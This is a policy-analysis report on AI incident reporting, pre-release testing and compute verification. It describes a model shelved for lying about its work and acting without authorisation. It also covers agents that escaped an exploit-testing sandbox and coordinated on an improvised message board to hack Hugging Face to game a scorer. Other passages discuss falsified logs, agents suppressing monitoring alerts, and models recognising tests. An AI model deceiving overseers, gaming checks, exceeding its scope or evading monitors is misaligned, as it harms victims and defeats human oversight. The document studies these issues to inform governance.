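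OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's whole code of practice, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A signatory can use a single report for all 27 EU countries, which is about the closest frontier AI has come to mutual recognition. But companies don't have to publish these reports in full, so outsiders can't tell whether a report has ever led a company to delay or change a release.

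### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal testing has stopped at least one release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the launch because its researchers raised concerns during internal tests. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed this the same day and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

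In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the company scrapped the release because the model had regressed from its predecessor in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. OpenAI decided to work on the safety of later models, which it expected to be even more capable.

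OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a leading company will sometimes give up a model over faults found in alignment tests, even when the model is better in other ways and commercial pressure favors release. The sacrifice may have been fairly small, though, because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two more models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). A company with nothing else to sell might have judged the same results differently. Zeff also describes the cancellation as rare.

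The OpenAI case is much weaker evidence about how an international system would work. OpenAI set its own standard and judged the result itself, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. No foreign institute had to agree, and nothing stopped a competitor from releasing a model with the same faults. A shared system would have to produce the same outcome even when a company wanted to launch and disputed the evidence.

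It would also need a threshold that others could apply. Jain's comparison with the previous model suggests that OpenAI's threshold was at least partly relative to that model. Such a comparison is a reasonable warning sign for one company but a poor international threshold, since a developer whose last model was very deceptive could easily meet it. A more capable model can also do more damage at the same rate of deception. The Network's guide wouldn't have helped here because it doesn't cover tests of tendencies such as deception and overreach.

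### When the model recognises the test

In the Network's third exercise, agents sometimes wrote that they were in a simulation. Seah and colleagues noticed at least two such cases in English for one model and five for the other. One agent created a false identity, used it to apply for a social security number, and then remarked that people should use "such simulations" responsibly. Suspecting a test may have made the model more willing to do harm, so tests can overstate a model's harmful behavior as well as understate it. Understating it is the more dangerous error, and it happens when a model behaves well only under test.

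Running more tests helps up to a point, but if a model recognises nearly all of them, making them more realistic helps far more. OpenAI ran a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks on Astra and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with an earlier model, according to Campus Technology. Suppose a different model misbehaves in one real task out of 1,000 and never when it recognises a test. If it recognised 95% of 54,000 test tasks, the other 2,700 would have a 93% chance of revealing at least one lapse. If it recognised 99.9%, only 54 tasks would remain, and the chance would fall to about 5%.

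Rost argues that disclosure can't resolve this kind of opacity, because it remains even with full access to the weights and training logs. This seems too strong as a general claim. Testers who can read a model's written reasoning will sometimes find remarks about the test, as Seah's did, although a model may detect signs of a test without mentioning them. Testers can also build tests from real work or compare test results with behaviour after release. Rost also offers the wider pattern only as a hypothesis, based on a single analyst's ratings.

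A testing standard can require safeguards on the basis of a high score alone, but it should require supporting evidence, such as signs that the model was trying, before lifting them after a low score. A model that breaks into the test network has that ability, but a model that fails may lack it, may have been prompted badly, or may have held back.

### Models in use before any release

Testing before public launch can miss months of internal use. The obvious fix is to test earlier, and OpenAI now does. According to its safety overview for Astra, the company introduced an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, along with stricter isolation and monitoring of the model's full activity, including its written reasoning. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August, once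 new security requirements were in place, according to its account of Astra's development. So a company can add a check this early without stopping all its work. But OpenAI ran this check itself, and it paused training after an incident, not because an outside evaluator told it to.

Other countries would find it harder to take part in testing a model that is still being trained. The model changes constantly during training, so by the time an eight-week evaluation ends, the company might no longer use the version that was tested. The standard would have to specify when to test, perhaps before the model first gets access to internal systems and again after any large gain in ability. Foreign testers would also be handling a commercial secret that their own governments might badly want. The developer's home institute would probably do the testing and pass on a summary, so the arrangement would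 again depend on countries recognizing and trusting each other's results.

Even a check before internal use would have missed the July break-in, because the agents were still under evaluation at the time. A standard would also need to cover how well testers isolate the model, who watches it and when they must stop the test. OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases would require structured safety documentation even earlier, before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) continues. An outside institute could not test every stage of such a run, so it would mostly audit the company's own records and arguments.

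## Incident reporting and early warning

Incident reporting is supposed to catch the failures that testing misses and keep other developers from repeating them.

An incident is an event in which an AI system causes serious harm or comes close to it. An incident that only comes close is a near miss, as when an agent gets into a hospital's network and an engineer happens to notice before the agent switches anything off. A precursor signal comes earlier, when nobody has been harmed but an observation shows that one of the conditions for an incident is in place. For example, an agent might reach the internet from a computer that should have no connection.

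Reporting duties depend on these boundaries. If a law covers only serious harm, officials would mostly receive reports of events they would have learned about from the news anyway, but if it covers every precursor signal, they would receive more reports than they could handle, because models constantly misbehave in small ways. The labels also depend on which harm is being considered. The July break-in was an incident for Hugging Face, which lost credentials and private code, but a precursor signal when considered as a step towards catastrophe.

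### From an alert to a published lesson

In the usual proposal, a monitoring tool or an employee detects something odd. Someone at the company then classifies it as a false alarm or a real incident and decides how urgent it is. If it is serious, the company sends a confidential report to a government office, which warns other developers with the same weakness and governments whose networks may be at risk. The warning leaves out commercial secrets and anything that would help an attacker. Later, investigators work out the cause and publish it. The steps after classification depend on it, because a company won't report what its staff have dismissed.

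To stop an attack in progress, a few people who can act need to hear about it within hours, even if some of the details are wrong. A report meant to help people learn from a past event can take weeks, but it should reach everyone and must be accurate.

When Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, it was still unclear whether the attacker had taken customer data, KQED reported. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* says the company published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, then corrected the stated length of the attack and, on 30 July, its account of which outside parties were involved. The company was right not to wait two weeks to raise the alarm, but its first notice was too incomplete to justify rewriting a safety standard.

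### What the agents did

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in software, on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model. The agents should have been isolated from the internet and from each other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated with help from another research group, Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an improvised message board on a shared internal server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Most of the 17,600 actions in the attack failed, according to Hugging Face's account in Fortune (2026), but the agents made enough attempts to succeed anyway.

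The incident began because some ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for another way to get a pass from the automated scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to evade. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined in anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help their "peers".

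METR's finding suggests that removing the impossible tasks would have helped more than hiding the test answers better. Accounts from July described the agents as stealing the answers, and hiding the answers better would have been the lesson if that had been the motive.

### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published on the same day as METR's, gives most of this timeline.

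| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training leave notes for each other on an internal server, then use it to reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees some of this in late May |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about agents probing the research network | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
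| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity crashes the server | OpenAI finds that agents had taken administrator control, shuts the server down and tells the software's maker about the flaw |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes the tests on a rebuilt server, and agents reach the internet again | OpenAI records no alert |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access on 13 July |
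| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | The public, but not whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems and set off an alert | OpenAI makes the connection and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Everyone |

OpenAI detected warning signs several times but failed to classify them correctly. Two weeks before the break-in, its responders knew that agents in a hacking test were using a message board nobody had given them, but the test continued. Even after the crash in July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the message board. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered a response sooner.

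OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of the server software, about the flaw on 6 July, a day after discovering the damage, and this part of the chain did work. Software companies have reported flaws to each other this way for decades, so OpenAI's staff knew what to send and to whom. They had no equivalent routine for reporting that agents from separate runs were working together.

A shared alert system could have saved about a week. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by 13 July, but OpenAI didn't suspect its own agents until 20 July. Hugging Face's investigation found the address of an OpenAI server. If Hugging Face had been able to send such traces to every frontier developer on 13 July, OpenAI could probably have stopped the tests before the agents got further into OpenAI's systems on 19 July, though that would still have been too late to help Hugging Face.

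Protecting Hugging Face would have required someone to act on the precursor signals in May or June. A shared standard could help by listing observable triggers, such as agents in separate runs communicating outside approved tools, so that an on-call engineer doesn't have to judge how dangerous the behavior looks. OpenAI is now writing its own triggers of this kind. It expects its teams to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. It estimates that its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach, though it made that estimate with hindsight.

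The warning could also have helped other companies. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. METR (2026) runs a small, voluntary version of a shared reporting channel, a catalogue of agent incidents that draws partly on private reports from companies.

### What the investigation left out

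METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't have read some 1,300 very long transcripts unaided, so they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They couldn't query the internal model that drove the attack. At least 96 of the transcripts contained commands that the agents had falsified, which is a problem for any reporting system that relies on a company's logs. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it.

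METR's agreed scope excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident, so METR could explain in detail why the agents attacked, but not why the run continued after 27 June, which another company's response team would most want to know. The Decoder reported that after the break-in, METR urged companies to log such events systematically and open the worst to independent investigation.

### What the law required

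OpenAI may have had no legal duty to disclose any of this. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. An official from that office testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

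Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the law might not apply. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". In July, when they wrote the paper, outsiders didn't know whether the agents had hidden anything. The falsified transcripts, which METR reported two weeks after the hearing, strengthen the case for deception, although the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. The catastrophic-risk condition would still be hard to meet.

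Under such a definition, a company has to know how dangerous an event was before it must report it, even though the report is supposed to help officials find that out. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of anything unexpected that reveals a safety failure or an advanced ability in a high-risk field. Even when SB 53 applies, it requires little more than the date and a short summary. Large developers must also submit periodic summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These could provide some early warnings, but only if the company sees the risk itself. OpenAI now wants California to strengthen the law.

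New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words. New York requires a report within 72 hours, but its law does not take effect until January 2027.

The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include serious harm to property and disruption of critical infrastructure. The code of practice gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But these duties apply to models on the European market, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the hacking.

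The number of reports California has received isn't public. SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests (text on the legal database Counsel Stack), and the first anonymised summary is due in 2027. The chair of the state assembly's privacy committee told the August hearing it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

None of the American state laws guarantees that a warning reaches another country. Agents linked to OpenAI hijacked a German website in May, but the incident became public only when Reuters reported it months later, according to Mission Local. The AI Act allows European officials to exchange confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. Governments have also begun promising to alert each other, through a planned US–China incident channel and the Paris Declaration, but they can't share incidents that companies haven't reported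 to them.

### Liability and silence

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He calls this a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices. He considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

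The suit gives other companies a reason to disclose less. Bonta uses OpenAI's disclosures against it, including an October report that internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. A rival's lawyers might well advise against publishing anything similar. METR felt a milder form of this pressure. It worried that its report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in, and admits that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

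The evidence on whether companies stay silent about incidents is mixed so far. OpenAI published the October finding after Bonta had announced his investigation, so the threat of a lawsuit didn't stop it, but the German case came out through the press. Companies have little to gain from silence when a victim has already noticed the attack, as Hugging Face had. They have much more to gain from withholding precursor signals that only they can see, and reports of those signals would have been the most useful in June.

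Liability can also bring out facts, because a court can compel a company to disclose internal records. Bonta's complaint criticises OpenAI's lack of transparency, and a court might order the company to hand over its records on the 27 June decision.

A common proposal for getting companies to report is to protect the reports. California's channel is confidential, but officials may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, and the law doesn't stop them from using a report to help build a case against the company that sent it. A stronger rule, closer to those in aviation, would bar officials from using a prompt and honest report against the company, which would still be liable for any harm they could prove by other means. Prosecutors would lose some evidence, but for precursor signals the loss seems small, since without protection they would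 rarely hear of them. Arnold and Llerena add that the law should set minimum requirements for risk assessments, because otherwise a company can avoid having anything to report by not looking for risks.

Whistleblowers can still report an incident when the company does not. SB 53 protects some of them, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who is eligible. SB 53 covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. An on-call responder at OpenAI on 27 June might have had a qualifying job, but to be protected on the second ground, that person would have needed reasonable cause to believe that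 a message board on an internal server could lead to dozens of deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

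## How limits on AI computing could be verified

Rules on compute, like incident reporting, have so far relied on companies to be honest. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, examined the EU's AI Act, a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force, and Britain's voluntary testing. None of them included an independent technical way to check a company's compute figures. If a company reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, officials have to trust that figure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) makes the general point that self-reporting doesn't replace outside verification. Between rival states, verification also has to work when a government is helping to hide the real figures.

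### Why proposals start with chips

Chips are easier to count than a model's abilities or its weights. A frontier training run uses thousands of them, which fill a building and draw megawatts of power. Nobody can count dangerous abilities, and three government institutes that tested the same model got different scores even for reading. A model's weights fit on a few hard drives, and a copy looks like any other file. Electricity is easy to measure, but most of it goes to things other than AI.

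Very few firms can make AI chips. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory itself. Inspectors at a handful of factories could therefore, in principle, see every new AI chip.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide verification into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They adapted these tasks from an agreement that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed to prevent the premature development of superintelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the tools in eight proposals by task and found that most attention had gone to chips already under monitoring.

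### One declared data centre

Suppose a country joins an agreement that requires permission for training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. The country declares a data centre that has 10,000 chips and draws about 10 megawatts. The declaration lists the chips, their owner and their work for the month. Training a permitted model took 60% of the chip-hours, answering customers' questions took 35%, and maintenance and idle time took 5%.

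Inspectors would visit a data center, count the chips, compare a sample of serial numbers with the declaration, and install tamper-evident cameras to detect any removal of chips. They might also compare the building with its plans to check for hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think countries could begin such inspections immediately if the host lets the inspectors in.

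The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that an inspector standing next to a running computer can learn essentially nothing about its calculations without special tools. One way to check a company's claim about how it trained a model is to rerun a sample of the training. During training, the company regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and a record of the data used since the previous snapshot. It also gives the inspectors a hash of each snapshot, which is a short string computed from the file. Any change to the file would change the hash, so the company can't swap snapshots later. The inspectors pick random stretches of the run, repeat the declared training from the snapshot at the start of each stretch, and check whether the result is close to the next snapshot.

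If 1% of the stretches were false and rerunning a false stretch always exposed it, 300 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one. But Baker and colleagues warn that a company might construct snapshots that pass the check without having done the training, and the tests to catch this are still a research problem.

Rerunning declared work can show that it took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Power meters can help detect undeclared work, because it either uses more power than the declared work needs or makes the declared work take suspiciously long. Network taps, which record a sample of the data passing between servers, can also reveal when servers aren't doing the kind of work the company declared. Chips that train a model together have to exchange large updates, while chips that answer customers mostly send out text. The company would have to explain any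 training traffic on servers it had declared as serving customers.

Finally, the inspectors add up the chip-hours. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours. If the inspectors can account for 95% of them, 360,000 are unaccounted for. At 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, that is enough for 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is well below the limit, but an operator who secretly used that many chip-hours every month could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about eight months.

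If the limit were 10²⁴, one month's measurement error could hide a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower limit doesn't in itself make monitored chips harder to keep within the rules, because inspectors monitor each chip individually. This seems too optimistic unless the measurements also become more precise. Otherwise the inspectors have to switch off the chips they can't check, which works at any limit but means the country loses the use of its data centre.

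Scher and Thiergart suggest a less drastic option: restricting the connections between chips. Groups of 128 chips could have fast internal links but very slow external ones, which could carry text to customers but not share training updates efficiently. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the company's code. But newer training methods need much less communication. Ansari cites startups that have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The computers training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

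### Inspection and secrecy

Inspectors need the model's weights, data and code to rerun the training, and these are the secrets the company most wants to protect. If the inspectors come from a rival country, giving them these secrets could be worse than the violation they are looking for.

Baker and colleagues propose a "trusted cluster", a small data centre that the inspectors and the company secure together. The inspectors supply and operate the computers, so the company can't rig the results. The company controls the building's communications and checks people as they leave, so the inspectors can't take the model with them. Only a short verdict leaves the building, which is too little data to contain the model. A thousand pass-or-fail answers carry at most 1,000 bits, while a frontier model's weights take up trillions of bits.

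The company and the verifier each have a reason to want control over the tests. A company that sees the tests in advance can prepare its model to pass them, but one that doesn't has to trust that they won't extract more information than they should. Baker and colleagues suggest limits that both sides can inspect, such as letting a test run the model but not read individual weights.

Confidential computing aims to do much the same inside a chip. Both sides agree on a program and encrypt their data so that only this program, on particular hardware, can use it. The chip runs the program and signs the result. The general principle, Lawfare explains, is that one country can prove to another that it ran the right test on the right data without revealing the data. UK AISI has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative considers the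 technology usable today, at limited scale, for computations that aren't very sensitive, but says countries would have to invest heavily in securing their data centres to use it for the most sensitive ones.

A more ambitious method is the zero-knowledge proof, which proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It could in theory show that a training run obeyed the rules without anyone rerunning it, but such proofs need too much computation to be practical for large training runs.

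The monitoring equipment also poses a risk, because a network tap could secretly copy data or shut down the servers. Baker and colleagues propose that both countries vet one simple, open design, scan the devices and take apart a random sample. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to reduce this risk by checking the data that enters and leaves a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides have to trust.

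Countries could still declare where their data centres are, even though an enemy could use the list to choose targets. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

### Tracking new chips

Countries in an agreement would track each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Every chip would have an identifier in a shared registry, and its owner would report each sale or move until it is destroyed. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips instead of all of them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work at present because so few factories make the chips. If tracking failed, the countries could halt production. However, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only technical feasibility, and halting the production of AI chips would be an extraordinary political step.

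A chip can also help to show where it is. A server at a known place sends it a challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the challenge being sent can't have come from more than 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can add a delay to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem nearer. Ansari reports an estimate that the system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. Its weakness is that anyone who extracts the key can answer from a computer in the right country while the chip runs somewhere else.

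Such checks may come into use without a treaty, because the United States already restricts chip exports. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe methods that could be ready in about a year for checking where exported chips are, who is using them and whether that use is prohibited. They suggest that the same methods could later help monitor international agreements. The technology might carry over fairly easily, but it would be awkward to base an agreement with China on a system that the United States built to keep chips out of China.

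### Checks built into the chip

A chip could also count its own operations. NVIDIA's H100, a widely used AI chip, already has counters for this, but NVIDIA designed them for debugging. Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

In a stronger design, thousands of small security blocks on the chip each hold an allowance that runs down with use. Unless the owner obtains a new signed licence before the allowance runs out, the blocks stop the circuits they control and the chip fails. Ten thousand such blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Inspectors wouldn't have to find a hidden chip to stop it, because it would soon run out of allowance. But whoever issues the licences could also shut down another country's AI industry, so some versions require the approval of several governments.

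No chip now in use has locks of this kind. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing just 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that developing the locks would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. On that estimate, a project that began now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, so the cooperation of the few firms that could install the locks today might no longer be enough.

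Such locks might not be secure, either. A graduate student with a laptop broke the security of an Intel chip feature in 2020, and those trying to evade an agreement would include governments with specialised laboratories. Ansari argues that chips don't need to be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves traces that inspectors can find later. This standard is easier to meet, because even a government would struggle to take apart and alter thousands of chips one by one. A flaw introduced at the factory would be worse, since every chip would have it.

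A separate guard processor in a sealed case could perform some of the same functions without changing the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. In April 2026 Ansari still rated the technology as needing research.

### Which tools exist

Ansari graded 20 mechanisms by readiness and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least ready. The table combines these grades with the problems that Baker and colleagues describe.

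| Tool | State in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections, cloud billing records, power meters | In use or ready to use | Show little about what the chips are computing |
| Chip registry, remote location checks | Need engineering but no new science | Chips sold earlier; stolen keys |
| Confidential computing | Commercial products and a small pilot | Not yet secure against states or ready for whole clusters |
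| Rerunning declared training | Research protocols | Faked snapshots; needs a trusted cluster |
| Network taps that see all traffic between chips | Designs | Require changes to equipment next to the chips |
| Tamper-resistant meters and licences in chips | Designs without working prototypes | Years of development and replacement |
| Several governments approving each training run with cryptographic keys | Idea | No agreed way to manage the keys or handle a government that doesn't reply |

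Physical access can make up for some of the missing technology, as Scher and Thiergart emphasise, but only if governments allow much more intrusive inspections. *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a review by a self-described non-expert, says that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, the data centres could be turned back on. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that countries could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

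### Finding hidden chips

All of these tools require a chip or a building to inspect. The best public evidence on how many chips outsiders can find comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose data Koopmanschap and Barten use. Epoch AI searched permits, company documents and satellite images for large data centres, and located facilities that hold 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced many more chips, 15.7 million (78%), to the companies that own them.

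Of the other 4.5 million, Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. The remaining 3.36 million belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

The chips that Epoch AI didn't locate aren't necessarily hidden, because it looked only for large facilities that it could confirm from public sources. Intelligence agencies can presumably find many more. But a million unlocated chips would fill a hundred data centres of 10,000 chips each, and one of those might be enough to break an agreement.

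Analysts identify data centres in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. A facility with 10,000 H100s can fit into about 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers that buildings of that size rarely have. Detection is reliable only above about 10 megawatts. This limit comes from a single open analysis, so a better-equipped government might detect smaller facilities.

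The limit also holds only if nobody is trying to hide the building. A government could put it underground, generate its own electricity so that no utility company has a record of the demand, and keep foreign aircraft out of its airspace. Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of cooling equipment, but somebody has to place them near a site already under suspicion. If a state is concealing its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 of them, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to hide.

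### Using several kinds of evidence

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement because a determined state can evade them. They rely instead on six layers of verification:

1. security features inside AI chips
2. network taps
3. power meters and other sensors
4. whistleblower programmes
5. interviews with staff
6. national intelligence agencies

Once fully built, each layer is supposed to verify on its own that declared work is real and within the rules, that known data centres do no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centres. The scheme would work only for projects that use thousands of chips for months, so it would spare universities and small companies but miss smaller violations.

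If each of the six verification layers had an independent 50% chance of catching a violation, together they would have a 98% chance. But staff interviews, whistleblowing and much intelligence work depend on people talking, so a small, loyal and closely watched team could defeat all three layers at once. If those three succeed or fail together, the combined chance falls to 94%. More seriously, only those three are available at short notice, and without the technical layers the combined chance falls to 50%. The 50% chance assumed for each layer is only an illustration, but the same dependence would weaken the scheme at other values.

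A government would have trouble keeping a large AI project secret for years because so many people would be involved. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini, not counting most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. However, AI now does a growing share of the research, so a secret project may need far fewer people than those models did.

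*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) divides the field differently, into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The names suggest that the categories differ in what a government has to rely on, which could be inspectors and institutions, evidence that it can check for itself, or the equipment in the data centre. Most of the tools above would fit one of these headings, and the paper describes the approaches as complementary. It also recommends that countries develop the tools in ways that both sides trust. Either government might reject a good device that the other had designed alone. The paper appeared under the Safe AI Forum's name on 24 November 2026. It has both Chinese and Western authors, which shows that researchers on both sides can agree on a framework, but not yet that their governments would accept inspections.

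Koopmanschap and Barten's tasks show where a system would fail, and Baker and colleagues' layers show what could still catch a violation after one tool has failed. Shih and colleagues' scheme is closest to what negotiators would need because it starts from the claims that two governments would want to check.

### When a dangerous model needs fewer chips

Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability, and better chips fit more compute into a smaller building. The table shows how much compute a hidden facility could supply in 116 days if every chip ran at 10¹⁵ operations per second, which is faster than chips run in real training.

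| Hidden H100s | Power | Compute in 116 days | What outsiders might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 10²⁷ FLOP | A very large industrial site |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 10²⁶ FLOP | Unusually large cooling equipment |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 10²⁵ FLOP | Chillers like those at a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10²⁴ FLOP | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

The strictest limits on total training compute in the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Satellite monitoring could provide much of the verification for a limit of 10²⁷, but with a limit of 10²⁴, a violator could train a forbidden model in a container behind a warehouse.

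The number of places to search also grows as facilities get smaller. By one estimate, the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses draw as much power as the smallest facility in the table. A violator might not have to train a model from scratch. Ansari notes that fine-tuning an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the compute used to train it originally. Someone who downloaded open weights from a 10²⁶ FLOP run could therefore alter the model substantially with less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

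As the limit on computing falls, finding hidden chips gets harder much faster than the other two tasks, because it depends on the size of the facility. Factory tracking follows individual chips, so it still works at a lower limit, although a thief would need to steal fewer of them. If tracking is good enough, hidden chips can come only from the stock that existed when the agreement began. That is a strong reason to register chips even before countries agree on a limit, since every untracked shipment adds to the stock that inspectors would later have to find. Registration won't help with consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out and which may become more useful for training as methods improve.

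Countries could respond by lowering the limit and monitoring smaller facilities. Scher and colleagues' proposal would begin monitoring at just 16 H100 chips. These changes would keep more of the dangerous projects within the rules, but inspectors would have to visit many universities and ordinary businesses, and the cost would rise each time the limit fell.

Countries could also try to slow the fall itself. Baker and colleagues mention limits on making and buying AI hardware, and perhaps on compute-intensive experiments with new algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) explores how countries might check limits on research, and warns that such work could also help people evade them. These rules would probably slow progress without stopping it, because large experiments leave traces in a data centre's records but a good idea for a more efficient algorithm may not.

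Baker and colleagues doubt that compute limits can keep a particular ability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to monitor the most advanced models and prepare defences before others can build similar models with fewer chips. Governments could use that time to improve DNA screening and vaccines in case someone engineers a virus. It is less clear how they should prepare for a model that escapes human control, so a delay may help less there unless alignment researchers use it well.

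## What experiments on verification have found

Researchers tested several verification tools in 2026. Most of the experiments examined whether an outsider can tell if an operator is secretly training a model on chips that it declares only answer customers' questions.

Training a model and using it to answer questions leave different physical traces. To answer a question, a chip runs text forward through the model. In training, it also works backward through the model to find how each weight should change, then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computing as the forward pass. The update mostly moves data in and out of memory, so the chip's power use changes noticeably while it lasts. An operator can rearrange these steps but can't train the model without changing its weights.

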